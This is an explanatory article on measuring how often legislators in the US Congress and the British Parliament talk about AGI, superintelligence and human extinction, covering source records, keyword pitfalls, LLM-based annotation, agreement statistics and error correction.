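# Counting talk of AGI and human extinction in parliamentary records

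## What do legislative records contain, and how is language in them counted?

Legislative records are the official accounts parliaments publish of what their members say, ask and put in writing, such as the Congressional Record in the United States and Hansard in Britain. Researchers who use these transcripts for counting and statistics call the approach text as data. They write software that searches millions of words for a subject, and use the results to trace when legislators began to discuss it, which of them did, and how much of the parliament's discussion was about it.

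Artificial intelligence (AI) has become one of those subjects, especially since OpenAI released the chatbot ChatGPT in November 2022. Most published studies count talk of AI in general. Only a few specifically count talk of AI that would match or surpass people, and of the possibility that it could escape human control or cause human extinction. In a general count, a member who praises AI for reading mammograms counts as much as one who fears human extinction.

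*Congress Isn't Ready for the AI Revolution*, a New York magazine article (Dugan, 2023), dates the first mention of artificial intelligence in the Congressional Record to 1964, when Senator Hubert Humphrey marvelled at machines that could read, remember and improve their performance. Humphrey's typescript, *Senator Humphrey Urges "Economic Revolution" for "Permanent Prosperity" Through Computer Knowledge* (Humphrey, 1964), describes machines with "almost every facet of artificial intelligence", but he prepared the address for a computer conference's luncheon at a Washington hotel on 23 April, not for the Senate floor. The most likely explanation is that a senator later had the text put into the Record, which was ordinary practice, so the phrase may well never have been spoken in Congress. In the Congressional Record (1964) for 25 May, for instance, Humphrey asks his colleagues' consent to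 print a Milwaukee Journal article on race relations in Hawaii, and the article follows in full.

### The Congressional Record

The *Congressional Record* comes out each day that Congress sits. GovInfo, the Government Publishing Office's website, offers daily issues from 1994 onward. Its guide to the *Record* lists four sections: the House of Representatives, the Senate, the Extensions of Remarks, and a Daily Digest that summarizes the day.

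The House and Senate sections consist mostly of floor speech. House rules require a "substantially verbatim" account, and according to House Practice's *Congressional Record* (2024), a chapter of the House's manual of procedure, members may correct only grammar, typography and technical slips. Both sections also contain words that members inserted. If a House member revises the substance of a speech, it appears as delivered and again, in a different typeface, as revised. When the House takes up a bill, the bill's text goes in as well, which matters a good deal for counts of rare terms. In December 2025, DefenseScoop's *NDAA would mandate new DOD steering committee on artificial general intelligence* (2025) described a clause in the annual defence bill that would make the Pentagon set up a panel on AGI. Such a clause can add the phrase "artificial general intelligence" to the Record before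 anyone debates the bill.

The Extensions of Remarks, which replaced an older Appendix in 1968, are even less a record of spoken words. Members use them for speeches they never gave and for outside material such as articles. At the start of each Congress, according to House Practice, the House gives all members standing permission to do this, but it limits outside material to two Record pages.

The Senate marks undelivered remarks with a bullet symbol, unless senators agree unanimously to print them as if spoken, according to Amer's (2008) *A User's Guide to the Congressional Record*, written for the Congressional Research Service. The marking of unspoken text began only in 1978 and is sometimes missing even now, according to McGill University's *Congressional Record* guide, so readers cannot tell whether earlier remarks, including Humphrey's 1964 mention, were spoken. The House marks unspoken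 words with a different typeface, which plain text files don't preserve, so software that counts words in those files may be unable to tell which were spoken.

### Committee hearings

The Congressional Record does not include committee hearings, which GovInfo publishes in a separate collection. Transcripts usually appear two months to two years after the hearing, according to GovInfo's *Congressional Hearings* guide. Each committee decides whether to publish, so some never appear. A count of hearings that mention AGI or extinction will therefore tend to fall in the most recent year or two, even if such mentions have become more common. Dividing by the number of published transcripts helps, but not if the committees that discuss AI most are also slow to publish.

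Researchers have built two large corpora from this material. *CoCoHD* (Hiray, Liu and colleagues, 2024) covers 32,697 hearings held by 86 committees of both chambers from January 1997 to January 2024, with transcripts for 32,435 of them. It standardizes the committees' names and lists the members and witnesses, but leaves each transcript as one long text. Gaps in recent years make it of little use for studying the period after ChatGPT's release. In a case study on fossil fuels, Hiray and colleagues found no transcripts from the House Energy and Commerce Committee for 2021 and 2022, when the committee prioritized video over text during the pandemic, and only a limited number for 2023.

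*C-QUERI* (Rudra, Magleby and Sikdar, 2025) does split the transcripts, into 3.3 million utterances from 16,130 hearings by 76 committees. It covers the 108th Congress, which first met in 2003, through the 117th, but includes only transcripts that were online by April 2022, before ChatGPT was released. The speakers are 1,774 committee members and 69,149 witnesses, or 39 witnesses for every member. A count of terms in hearings that doesn't separate members from witnesses can therefore easily reflect whom Congress invites as much as what its members say.

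### Hansard

Hansard covers both Houses of the British Parliament, the elected Commons and the unelected Lords. By its own description it is substantially verbatim, though its editors remove repetitions and obvious mistakes. The Commons part covers the main Chamber and Westminster Hall, a second debating room, and includes petitions, corrections and ministers' written statements. The Lords part covers the Chamber and Grand Committee, where peers consider bills and other business in a separate room. Commons committees that examine bills have their own reports. Select committees, whose evidence sessions are the nearest British equivalent of congressional hearings, publish the evidence on their own web pages. Members' words from either Chamber are usually online within three hours.

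A member of either House can send a minister a written question and receive a written reply, so a phrase like "superintelligence" can enter the official record without a debate. Hansard stopped publishing written answers in October 2014, and UK Parliament's *Publications & records* page lists written questions and answers separately from debates. A long series drawn only from Hansard therefore loses written answers in 2014, and two researchers who both report on "Parliament" may have searched different records. Most text from before 2010 comes from scans of bound volumes, and a search can miss a word if the scan misread a letter.

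### Four terms as legislators use them

Artificial general intelligence, or AGI, usually means AI that matches people at most intellectual tasks. Superintelligence, which bills tend to call artificial superintelligence or ASI, means AI that greatly exceeds people at almost all of them. An existential risk is a risk of human extinction or an equally permanent catastrophe. Loss of control means that people can no longer direct, correct or stop an AI system. Counting this language requires definitions about this precise, but legislators do not always keep to them.

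AGI has entered US law through the defence act that took effect on 18 December 2025. According to AGORA's *FY2026 NDAA, Section 1535 ("Artificial Intelligence Futures Steering Committee")* (2025), an entry in a database of AI legislation, the act orders a new Pentagon committee to assess where AI is heading and report to Congress by the end of January 2027. DefenseScoop described the committee's subject as the military implications of AGI and other advanced AI.

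The border between AGI and superintelligence is less clear. *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar's summary of their bill, counts a system as superintelligent if it can "match or exceed" people's cognitive performance across a broad range of tasks, or if it can plan and carry out the disempowerment of humanity. The word "match" means the ban would also cover AGI as it is usually defined. A 2025 bill by Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal sets a higher bar. Its definition requires superhuman cognitive performance and long-term autonomous operation, according to a paraphrase by CongressDocket, a site that summarizes bills. The bill's text, in AGORA's *Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025* (2025), also lists a "loss-of-control scenario" as one kind of adverse AI incident. Two members can therefore use "superintelligence"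 with different thresholds in mind, and a search for the word will count both uses together.

Speech is looser than drafting. In the Congressional Record (2026) for 25 February, Sanders warns the Senate that "superintelligent AI" could become independent of human control and pose an "existential threat to the human race", and that people could "lose control over the planet". He also quotes OpenAI's charter on "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work". That is the charter's definition of AGI, but Sanders never uses the term. A search of his speech for the exact phrases "artificial general intelligence", "superintelligence", "existential risk" and "loss of control" finds nothing at all. (A careless search for the letters "agi" does find something: the word "unimaginable".)

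### From transcript to number

A researcher first collects the transcripts and decides whether to include Extensions of Remarks, bill texts, hearings or written questions in the count. The researcher then cleans the text. For example, the Congressional Record's narrow columns break words across lines, so a search for "superintelligence" will miss "superintel-ligence" until software rejoins the word.

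Next the software splits the text into speech turns, the usual unit of counting. A speech turn is one uninterrupted contribution by one speaker. Transcripts put the speaker's name in front of each turn, but Rudra and colleagues found that hearings vary in their use of titles, capitals and full names, which makes turns harder to separate automatically. They combined a language model that recognizes names with hand-written rules, then checked 5,000 of the turns by eye. About 94 percent were right. Of the 302 errors, 226 merged separate turns and 76 split a single turn.

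The error rate also varied over time, from 4 in 500 for the 112th Congress to 77 in 500 for the 117th. When turns are merged, a witness's warning can be attributed to the member who spoke just before, so an apparent change in members' language could be partly due to a change in the error rate.

Researchers then have to identify the speaker and party for each turn. Rudra and colleagues matched names to the published details of each hearing and to a directory of members, and noted that the hearing details sometimes leave out people who were in the room. GovInfo's member search field for the Record covers voters as well as speakers, so a search by name can return pages on which the member only voted.

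The researcher then draws up a dictionary, a list of words that stand for one subject, and the software finds every turn that contains at least one of them. The result is a keyword count. Its quality depends on precision, the share of retrieved passages that are about the subject, and recall, the share of all relevant passages that the search retrieves. For example, a search for AI risk that included the phrase "out of control" would retrieve an irrelevant passage from the day of Sanders's speech, in which Senator Chris Murphy used the phrase to describe the Department of Homeland Security (Congressional Record, 2026).

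Duplicates have to be removed from the count. Some come from the revised House speeches. Others come from hearings, where a witness's prepared statement usually follows the transcript of the witness reading from it, as LibAnswers' *How can I find transcripts on hearings* explains. The bound edition of the Record is a third source. After each session, the Publishing Office gathers the daily issues into permanent volumes with new page numbers and, according to GovInfo's *Congressional Record (Bound Edition)* guide, somewhat edited and rearranged text. Someone who searches the daily and bound editions together counts much of what was said in Congress twice, and a program that deletes only identical passages will miss some of the copies because the wording differs slightly.

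Parliaments talk more in some years than in others, so the raw count alone is a poor measure of how much attention a subject gets. The last step is therefore to divide the count by the total number of speeches or words, which gives the subject's salience, its share of all speech.

These choices can greatly affect the results, as an invented example shows. In a parliament's first year, members give 1,000 speeches of 500 words each. Eight members mention superintelligence, each in one speech. Six of them use the word once and two use it twice. In the second year, members give 2,000 speeches of the same length. One member gives nine speeches on superintelligence, and three others give one each. Of these twelve speeches, one by the first member uses the word 29 times, and the other eleven use it once each.

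| Measure | Year 1 | Year 2 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Raw mentions | 10 | 40 | four times as many |
| Mentions per million words | 20 | 40 | doubled |
| Speeches containing the word | 8 | 12 | up by half |
| Share of all speeches | 0.8% | 0.6% | down by a quarter |
| Distinct speakers | 8 | 4 | halved |

Every row is correct, so a newspaper could report that talk of superintelligence had quadrupled, and a sceptic could reply that half as many members mention it. The number of distinct speakers is the better guide to whether a concern has spread through a chamber, provided the periods are equally long, since a two-year Congress will nearly always include more speakers who mention the subject than a single year. One of the two shares is a better guide to how much room the subject takes up, and which one depends on whether a speech with 29 mentions should count for more than a speech with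 one.

Duplicates affect these measures unequally. If the enthusiast revises the speech with 29 mentions but keeps them all, and the record includes both versions, raw mentions in the second year rise to 69, almost seven times the first year's figure. The number of speeches rises only from 12 to 13, and the number of speakers stays at four.

The size of the unit also affects the count. Hearings in C-QUERI average about 206 utterances. If AGI comes up in only one utterance of a hearing of average length, a researcher counting by hearing would count the whole hearing as mentioning AGI, while one counting by utterance would count about half a percent of it.

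## Which search words and classifiers find talk of AGI and extinction, and how accurate are they?

All of these measures treat a speech containing the search word as being about AI, but speeches containing "extinction" or "AGI" often aren't. A member who mentions extinction may well be talking about a species such as salmon, and in Congress "AGI" meant adjusted gross income, a tax term, long before it meant artificial general intelligence.

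### What each word wrongly catches

"AGI" is the most troublesome search term because in American tax law it stands for adjusted gross income, a person's income after certain deductions. Congress uses this figure to decide who qualifies for farm subsidies. The Congressional Record's *Farm, Nutrition, and Bioenergy Act of 2007* (2007) contains a Senate debate on whether to end subsidies for full-time farmers with incomes above $750,000. Senator Saxby Chambliss, who opposed the limit, says "AGI" 13 times in one speech. A count that didn't check what the abbreviation meant would wrongly classify his speech as being about artificial general intelligence.

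Dropping every speech that spells out "adjusted gross income" removes Chambliss's, which uses the full phrase three times, but misses speeches that use only the abbreviation. Vote Smart, a site that collects politicians' statements, reproduces a passage from a floor speech on the 2012 agriculture spending bill in which a member defends "the AGI limitation" without explaining it. A researcher could instead drop speeches in which AGI appears near "farm", "tax" or "income", but that would also remove a speech about taxing the companies that build AGI, or one about a basic income for the people it puts out of work.

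These false matches also cluster in time. Senator Dick Durbin noted in the 2007 debate that Congress writes a farm bill roughly every five years, and income limits tend to come up each time. They came up again after ChatGPT's release, when *Farm Bill and Farmer Income Caps* (Clayton, 2024) reported that the Senate's plan would restrict payments to farmers with an adjusted gross income (AGI) above $700,000. The next year, the Congressional Record Index's *Taxation* (2025) listed a bill to raise an adjusted gross income limit for performing artists. A researcher who plots the bare abbreviation could mistake a farm bill for a surge of interest in AI. Searching for "artificial general intelligence" avoids nearly all of these false matches but misses members who use only the initials. The problem is mostly American, since the British tax system uses "adjusted net income".

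"Superintelligence" produces far fewer false matches, because it has hardly any use outside AI. The false matches are names, such as Meta's division Meta Superintelligence Labs, Ilya Sutskever's company Safe Superintelligence, and Nick Bostrom's book *Superintelligence*. A senator who criticizes Meta over chatbots and children may name the lab without mentioning machines that surpass people. The lab and the company are both newer than ChatGPT, so their names add false matches only to the later part of a series, where they can be mistaken for growth in talk of superintelligence.

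Legislators call many things existential, including climate change, wars, the national debt and the closure of village pubs. Narrowing the search to "existential threat" still returns speeches about climate change and war, because the phrase is common there too. No list of excluded words will reliably remove the false matches that involve AI. For example, a member who calls AI an existential threat to songwriters means that a profession might not survive, not that humans might go extinct.

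A search for "extinction" retrieves debates on wildlife, fisheries and dying languages, and in Britain debates on the policing of Extinction Rebellion, a climate protest group. "Human extinction" is more precise but misses much relevant talk. For example, the one-sentence statement that hundreds of AI researchers and executives signed in May 2023 mentions the "risk of extinction from AI" but contains neither "human extinction" nor "existential". Searches for those terms can therefore miss a speech that quotes the whole statement.

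"Loss of control" is a standard category of aircraft accident, and members also use the phrase about borders, prisons and public spending. In debates on AI, it may refer to artists losing control of their work or patients losing control of their data. Speakers who mean humans losing control to AI often use the verb instead, as when Sanders warned that people could "lose control" over the planet, or a different word such as "uncontrollable".

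### What the words miss

Searching for the four exact phrases also misses relevant speeches, such as the one by Sanders, which contains none of them. People who fear that AI could destroy the world often use everyday language, saying that it could wipe us out or that the machines might decide they can do without us.

*Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (Swoboda, Uuk and colleagues, 2025) found that both believers and critics switch between terms without distinguishing them. In one article, the AI researcher Yoshua Bengio appears to treat "catastrophic risk", "extreme risk" and "existential threat" as synonyms. Aidan Gomez, who heads the AI company Cohere and thinks the subject gets too much attention, has used "existential threats", "doomsday scenarios" and "long-term risks" interchangeably. Legislators who borrow from such people will use the same mix of terms, so a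 search for "existential" alone will find only part of what they say on the subject. Adding "catastrophic" finds more, but also brings in speeches about power cuts and bank failures.

The term "existential risk" usually covers permanent catastrophes short of extinction as well, but Swoboda and colleagues propose using it mainly for extinction, since most of the public argument is about that. A researcher has to choose a definition before drawing up a list of search words, because a speech about a permanent AI-run dictatorship counts only under the broader one.

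One person is unlikely to think of all the missing words. In *Computer-Assisted Keyword and Document Set Discovery from Unstructured Text*, King, Lam and Roberts asked 43 people, mostly politics students at a selective college, for keywords that would pick out posts about Obamacare, the American health insurance reform, from 10,000 Twitter posts containing the word "healthcare". The participants could look at a sample of the posts. The median list had eight words. Of the 149 different words suggested, 66 percent appeared on only one person's list, and no two lists were the same.

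The lists also led to different findings. King and colleagues ran a second version about the 2013 Boston Marathon bombing, used each person's list to collect posts, and measured how positive or negative the posts were on average. Depending on the list, the public mood in the following month appeared to range from very negative to fairly positive. All 43 lists looked sensible, and the participants would have recognized most of each other's words as good ones they hadn't thought of.

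The words people use for a subject also change. Supporters of gay marriage came to call it "marriage equality", so a search for only the older phrase would have wrongly suggested that the debate was fading. A search for "AGI" would have the same problem if members began to say "superintelligence" instead. People usually choose words that suit their side, so a search list that misses one side's words gives a biased picture of the debate.

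### Building a better list

King and colleagues base their remedy on the observation that people are bad at recalling words but good at recognizing them. The description below applies it to AI speeches instead of their Twitter posts.

1. The researcher picks a reference set of speeches that are certainly about the subject, for example those that contain both "superintelligence" and "AI" and that a reader has checked. All other speeches about AI form the search set.
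2. Software trains several statistical classifiers to tell the two sets apart by their words.
3. The classifiers then go through the search set and make mistakes, taking some of its speeches for members of the reference set. These mistakes are the useful part, since a speech that looks like the reference set without containing the seed word probably expresses the same idea in other words. One vote from any classifier is enough to put a speech in this target group.
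4. For each word in the search set, the software compares the share of target speeches that contain it with the share of the remaining speeches that do. A word in 5 of 10 target speeches and 15 of 50 others goes on the target list, because 50 percent is more than 30 percent. It then ranks the words by how well they separate the two groups.
5. The researcher reads both ranked lists, picks the good words, adds them to the search and starts again.

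The human stays in charge because the software can't determine which sense of a word the researcher wants. King and colleagues give the example of "sandy", which could mean a hurricane, a member of Congress, a cookie or a type of beach. For extinction talk, the main weakness is probably the small reference set. It has only a few dozen speeches that are certainly on the subject, many by the same enthusiasts, so the classifiers may learn those members' favourite phrases instead of the subject.

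Requiring an AI term nearby, for example in the same speech turn or within 50 words of "extinction", removes many false matches, including nearly all those about salmon. It doesn't remove speeches about the threat AI poses to songwriters. With a wide window, the search also matches speeches that complain about the electricity use of AI data centres and later call climate change existential. With a narrow one, it misses speeches that mention AI at the start and then refer to "these systems" for ten minutes. "AI" can also stand for avian influenza or artificial insemination, so the search could count a farm debate by mistake.

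No single word list is both broad and precise, so researchers increasingly search with a broad list and then filter the results. *Meeting the Coming Wave* (Chueri and Törnberg, 2026), a study of how 33 parliaments discuss AI and work, searched 1,514,950 speeches with a broad dictionary of AI and automation terms and found 19,411 candidates. A large language model (LLM) then read the candidates and kept 5,317, or 27 percent, and its results did well when checked against human coders. The dictionary was deliberately broad because the second stage can remove false matches but can't recover speeches that the dictionary missed. The study covered employment, not AGI or extinction, but the design suits any rare subject.

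Measuring how much a dictionary misses requires reading speeches it did not retrieve. When the subject is rare, even a large sample can leave many misses undetected. If a reader finds nothing relevant in *n* randomly chosen speeches, the true share could still be as high as about 3 in *n*, at 95 percent confidence. Suppose someone read a random 1,000 of the roughly 1.5 million speeches that Chueri and Törnberg's dictionary did not retrieve, and found none about AI and work. Up to 0.3 percent of the 1.5 million, or about 4,500 speeches, could still be relevant, nearly as many as the study found. It makes more sense to sample where misses are likely, for instance among speeches that contain "technology" or "machines" together with "humanity", but this gives no estimate for the whole record unless the researcher also samples the rest and weights the results.

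### Annotation by language model

LLM annotation starts from a codebook, the written instructions a research team would otherwise give to human coders. The codebook defines each category, sets rules for what to include and exclude, and usually contains some examples. The researcher sends the model the codebook and a speech, and the model returns a label, often with a short reason or the passage the label is based on.

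Much of a codebook covers ambiguous cases. *Supercharging Agenda Setting Research* (2026), a project that sorts speeches from 28 European parliaments by policy topic, classifies speeches that mention both a policy area and an instrument by the area, so a change to mortgage tax counts as housing. Its human coders must choose a topic even when unsure, but may answer "do not know" in impossible cases. A codebook for extinction needs comparable rules. For example, a half-hour speech on AI and schools with one sentence about extinction should probably be included in a count of mentions, but probably not classified as a speech about extinction.

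The main advantage of a model over keywords is that it can take account of how the speaker is using the word. The sentences below are invented, but members say things like them.

| Sentence | Contains "extinction" | What the speaker does |
|---|---|---|
| I believe AI could drive us to extinction. | Yes | Asserts the risk |
| Hundreds of scientists have warned of extinction from AI. | Yes | Reports a view |
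| Talk of AI and extinction is science fiction. | Yes | Denies the risk |
| Has the minister assessed the extinction risk from AI? | Yes | Asks |
| These machines could kill every one of us. | No | Asserts the risk |

A keyword count finds four of the five speeches, but only one of those four asserts the risk, and the speech it misses is the bluntest. Denials are not rare, because critics have to name an idea to reject it. Swoboda and colleagues cite the computer scientist Melanie Mitchell, who called the claim that AI could destroy humanity "very unlikely and speculative" in a newspaper interview. A keyword count would include her among people talking about the destruction of humanity.

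Reported views are the most difficult to classify. A member who quotes a scientist's warning usually agrees with it, but a minister may repeat an alarming phrase only because it was in the question. The codebook has to specify what counts as agreement, such as proposing to act on the warning, and it should have a category for speakers who don't reveal what they think. Otherwise, the model has to label them as agreeing or disagreeing.

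Dictionaries can't make these distinctions, even with rules about neighbouring words. *Elite Polarization in European Parliamentary Speeches* (Iakovlev, 2026), a study of how politicians talk about each other, explains that the words next to a politician's name often describe that person's circumstances rather than the speaker's opinion of them. A speaker who says "the minister faces a disastrous situation" may not be blaming the minister. Iakovlev used an LLM to find every reference to another politician in British, Hungarian and Italian debates and rate the speaker's attitude. Checks found no invented references, and the ratings were accurate to about 10 percent of the scale. In two of the three countries, the model also found at least as many of the references as human coders did. Attitudes to a rival are easier to detect than attitudes to a hypothetical catastrophe, but both tasks require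 separating the speaker's own view from the surrounding words.

As a precaution, Chueri and Törnberg did not tell the model the speaker's party or whether it was in government, so the model was less likely to base a label on what such a politician would typically say. It may still recognize a famous senator's style. They also kept the excerpt supporting each label, so a reader can quickly check a surprising result.

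### Measuring accuracy when the subject is rare

Suppose a researcher has 1,000 speeches about AI, and 30 of them concern human extinction. A classifier, which could be a dictionary or an LLM, has a sensitivity of 90 percent, meaning that it flags 90 percent of the speeches on extinction. Its specificity is 97 percent, meaning that it correctly leaves alone 97 percent of the others. Those sound like good figures. This is what comes out, rounded to whole speeches:

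| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| About extinction | 27 | 3 | 30 |
| Not about extinction | 29 | 941 | 970 |
| Total | 56 | 944 | 1,000 |

The classifier flags 56 speeches, of which 27 are about extinction, so its precision is about 48 percent. It finds 27 of the 30 speeches on extinction, so its recall (also called sensitivity) is 90 percent. Precision is low because there are 32 ordinary speeches for every one on extinction. The classifier wrongly flags only 3 percent of the ordinary speeches, but that amounts to 29 speeches, more than the 27 it flags correctly.

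Overall accuracy does not show this. The classifier labels 968 of the 1,000 speeches correctly, or 96.8 percent, but a program that never flags anything would label 97 percent correctly.

Cohen's kappa, a measure of agreement between two coders, deals with the problem by subtracting the agreement that chance alone would produce:

kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) ÷ (1 − chance agreement)

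Kappa is 1 when two coders agree on everything and 0 when they agree no more often than they would by chance. In the example, one coder is a human who gets everything right and flags 3 percent of the speeches, and the other is the classifier, which flags 5.6 percent. If both flagged speeches at random, they would both flag the same speech 0.03 × 0.056, or about 0.2 percent, of the time, and both leave it unflagged 0.97 × 0.944, or about 91.6 percent, of the time. Chance agreement is therefore about 91.7 percent. Their actual agreement is 96.8 percent, so kappa is (0.968 − 0.917) ÷ (1 − 0.917), or roughly 0.61, compared with 0 for the program that never flags anything.

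Many studies instead combine precision and recall into one number, F1, which is twice their product divided by their sum. In the example, F1 is 0.63. Others report Krippendorff's alpha, which resembles kappa but works for any number of coders. Accuracy or percent agreement alone shows very little about a category as rare as extinction.

### How well models do in tests

The newest models generally agree with people about as well as people agree with each other, though human agreement is sometimes low. In *Observational Equivalence of LLM and Human Annotation*, Nakamura, Tan and Yean (2026) took one concept from each of 14 political science studies and drew 100 texts per study. The three researchers and 13 LLMs labelled the texts using the same codebooks. In the seven studies where the humans agreed more, average alpha was 0.61 among the humans and ranged from 0.47 to 0.64 between the humans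 and the models, excluding one old, weak model. In the other seven, it was 0.28 among the humans and ranged from 0.29 to 0.44 between the humans and the same models.

Rare categories were difficult for everyone. In four studies where fewer than 14 percent of the labels were positive, the humans agreed on more than 85 percent of texts, yet alpha stayed below 0.45. One of the four asked whether speeches at the United Nations present climate change as a security threat, which is fairly close to the subject here. The coders agreed on 87 percent of those texts, with an alpha of 0.43. Nakamura and colleagues deliberately avoided practice rounds and discussion, so trained coders would presumably have done better, but extinction would be rarer still in most collections of AI speeches.

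The models also had more trouble with texts that divided the humans. In the seven better studies, the models matched a given human on 89 percent of the texts where the other two humans agreed, and on 66 percent where they didn't. Much of the apparent model error therefore comes from ambiguity in the text or the instructions. When the three humans rewrote one vague codebook with clearer definitions and rules for mixed cases, their agreement with each other rose from 0.27 to 0.64. Most of the recent models improved as well, though two small ones got worse, perhaps because they couldn't handle the longer instructions.

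If some texts remain ambiguous, the result can be reported as a range. Nakamura and colleagues propose computing a category's share twice, once counting every ambiguous text as a no and once counting every one as a yes. If 20 of 1,000 AI speeches clearly assert an extinction risk and 15 more could be read either way, the share is between 2 and 3.5 percent. The ambiguous speeches will often be ones in which a member quotes a warning without commenting on it.

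A codebook that works well for the team that wrote it can also work badly for others. *When F1 Is Not Enough* (Tai and Li, 2026) discusses a codebook for statements in which politicians claim credit for European summits. The original coders reached an alpha of 0.78 after several rounds of training, while independent coders who had only the published text reached about 0.43. Much of the method was apparently never written down, so a language model given the codebook would lack it too.

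Tai and Li recommend looking at five to ten disagreements of each type and checking whether the model failed to apply a clear rule, the rule was unclear, the human label was wrong, or researchers still need to decide what the concept covers. In the summit codebook, they found that one rule put sentences with "must" or "should" in the category for statements that credit nobody, while another allowed politicians to claim credit for future actions. Talk of extinction is nearly always about the future, so a codebook for it would need an explicit rule for sentences that begin "if we lose control of these systems". Their repair raised the F1 of Meta's Llama model for one category from 0.59 to 0.65 on texts it hadn't seen. A further change they designed for Google's Gemma helped that model but made Llama worse, so anyone who switches models should test the codebook again.

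*Concept Navigation and Classification via Open-Source Large Language Model Processing* (Kubli, 2025) comes closest to the subject. It used an LLM to label 19,538 sentences from European Parliament debates on AI between 2000 and 2023. Two trained assistants coded a sample, and their agreement (alpha) was 0.73 on whether a sentence framed AI in a particular way and 0.60 on which frame it used. In choosing the frame, the model had a precision of 0.40 and a recall of 0.74. (The reported F1 is 0.73, but the usual formula gives 0.52 for those two figures. The scores may have been averaged across frames in different ways.) The test was also easier than real use, because Kubli kept only the 996 of 1,250 sentences on which the assistants agreed. The frames include "AI Risks", "AI Concerns" and "AI Limitations" but have no separate category for extinction, so a count of "AI Risks" would combine human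 extinction with risks such as biased hiring software.

Accurate labels can still lead to wrong conclusions. In *Large Language Model Hacking*, Baumann, Röttger and colleagues (2025) repeated 37 labelling tasks from published studies with 18 LLMs and used the labels to test 2,361 hypotheses, such as whether one party's manifestos are further to the right than another's. Even with the best models, about 31 percent of the conclusions differed from those based on human labels. For some models, the figure exceeded 65 percent on tasks that involved ideology or frames. Errors were most common where the evidence was borderline. A researcher who tried several models and a few prompt wordings could produce a false positive for 94 percent of the hypotheses with no real effect.

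These models date from 2025 or earlier, and current ones are much stronger. Nakamura and colleagues would also object that some of the 31 percent may be mistakes by the human labelers. Both points are reasonable, but a researcher could still pick, perhaps without meaning to, whichever prompt gives the more interesting graph of rising alarm about AI. Researchers can easily guard against this by choosing the model and prompt before looking at the results, and by publishing every version they try.

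Baumann and colleagues also found that tests using 100 human labels alone gave false positives about 10 percent of the time, compared with 30 to 40 percent when human and LLM labels were mixed without correction. But at the rate in the example, 100 random AI speeches would contain about three relevant to extinction, far too few to compare parties or years. Statistical corrections that combine a small human sample with many LLM labels reduce false positives, but they increased the rate at which tests missed real effects by up to 60 percentage points.

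### Correcting the count, and how a false trend arises

If the researcher knows how often the classifier errs, there is a simple way to correct the total. It comes from epidemiology, where Walter Rogan and Beth Gladen published it in 1978 for estimating how common a disease is from an imperfect test. The share of speeches that the classifier flags has two parts, the extinction speeches it catches and the ordinary speeches it flags by mistake:

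flagged share = sensitivity × true share + (1 − specificity) × (1 − true share)

Solving for the true share gives the Rogan-Gladen formula:

true share = (flagged share + specificity − 1) ÷ (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

In the example, the flagged share is 5.61 percent before rounding. The formula gives (0.0561 + 0.97 − 1) ÷ (0.90 + 0.97 − 1) = 0.0261 ÷ 0.87 = 0.03, or 3 percent. This is the true share, even though the classifier flagged nearly twice as many speeches as it should have. The formula corrects only the total. It doesn't identify which 27 of the 56 flagged speeches were flagged correctly, so it can't be used to find the members who gave them.

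The corrected share also depends heavily on the classifier's specificity. If the true specificity is 97 percent but the researcher assumes 98, the corrected share comes out at 4.1 percent; if the researcher assumes 96, it comes out at 1.9 percent. A hand-coded sample seldom measures specificity that precisely. If a reader checks 300 speeches that are not about extinction and the classifier has flagged nine of them, the estimated specificity is 97 percent, but the 95 percent confidence interval runs from about 94.4 to 98.4 percent. The corrected share could then be anywhere from practically zero to about 4.5 percent.

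Comparisons over time are riskier still, because error rates can change. Suppose the true share stays at 3 percent the next year, again among 1,000 AI speeches, but specificity falls from 97 to 94 percent. This could easily happen if members start calling AI an existential threat to newspapers or mentioning Meta Superintelligence Labs. The classifier now flags 27 real speeches and 58 false ones, 85 in all, up from 56. Talk of extinction appears to have risen by half when it hasn't risen at all. Applying the formula with last year's error rates makes the false increase larger, as the corrected share more than doubles, from 3 to 6.3 percent.

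A real doubling, from 30 speeches to 60 with unchanged error rates, would produce about 82 flags, so we can't tell a real doubling from no change from the count alone. The count can also fall when the subject is as common as before. If members switch to words that the classifier doesn't recognize and sensitivity drops from 90 to 60 percent, the number of flags falls from 56 to 47.

Researchers can guard against this by running one version of one model over all the years at once, and by hand-coding a sample from each period instead of one sample for the whole series. For extinction, they can also simply read every flagged speech. In the example that means 56 speeches, perhaps a day or two of work. This removes all 29 false positives, whatever the specificity was that year, so the only remaining errors are the three speeches the classifier missed.

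## How did parliamentary talk of AI change after ChatGPT?

The best-known figures on AI in parliaments are in the AI Index, an annual report from Stanford University's Institute for Human-Centered Artificial Intelligence (HAI). They come from searching parliaments' websites for the phrase "artificial intelligence", a much cruder method than using codebooks and language models. They show how often legislators mention AI in general, but not how often they mention AGI or extinction.

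### The AI Index counts

Stanford HAI's *2021 AI Index Report* (2021) covers 2011 to 2020, before ChatGPT. For the report, the consultancy McKinsey searched the proceedings of the American, British and Canadian legislatures separately for "artificial intelligence" and "machine learning", but not for their abbreviations. In 2020, mentions kept rising in the United States and Britain but fell in Canada.

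The national figures count different things. The American series counts events in the Congressional Record, such as the reading of a bill, no matter how many members mention AI during each event. The British and Canadian series count individual members' remarks. A debate in which ten members each make one remark about AI would therefore count once in the American series and ten times in the British one.

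One of that edition's headline findings was that the Congress of 2019 and 2020 mentioned AI more than three times as often as the one before. The figure comes from Bloomberg Government, a data company, which counted legislation, committee reports and publications of the Congressional Research Service, which does research for members. It doesn't cover speeches or use the Congressional Record, although the headline refers to the "congressional record". The two-year total was 173 pieces of legislation, 70 committee reports and 243 research publications, so research staff produced half of the 486 documents.

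Stanford HAI's *Artificial Intelligence Index Report 2025* (2025) has a much wider count. The Index's staff searched the 2016 to 2024 proceedings of 73 countries, Hong Kong and Macao for "artificial intelligence" in the local language. Each session that contains the phrase counts once, however often the phrase appears. The total rose 21.3 percent, from 1,557 sessions in 2023 to 1,889 in 2024, when it was more than nine times as high as in 2016. The phrase came up in 57 of the 75 places in 2024, most often in Spain (314 sessions), Ireland (145) and Australia (123). Over the nine years, Spain had the most sessions (1,200), followed by Britain (710).

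The "75 major countries" in the report's highlights include Andorra, San Marino and the Isle of Man, but not the European Parliament. China's National People's Congress doesn't publish its full proceedings, so the staff searched the premier's annual work report instead. China's count can therefore never exceed one a year, however much its delegates talk about AI.

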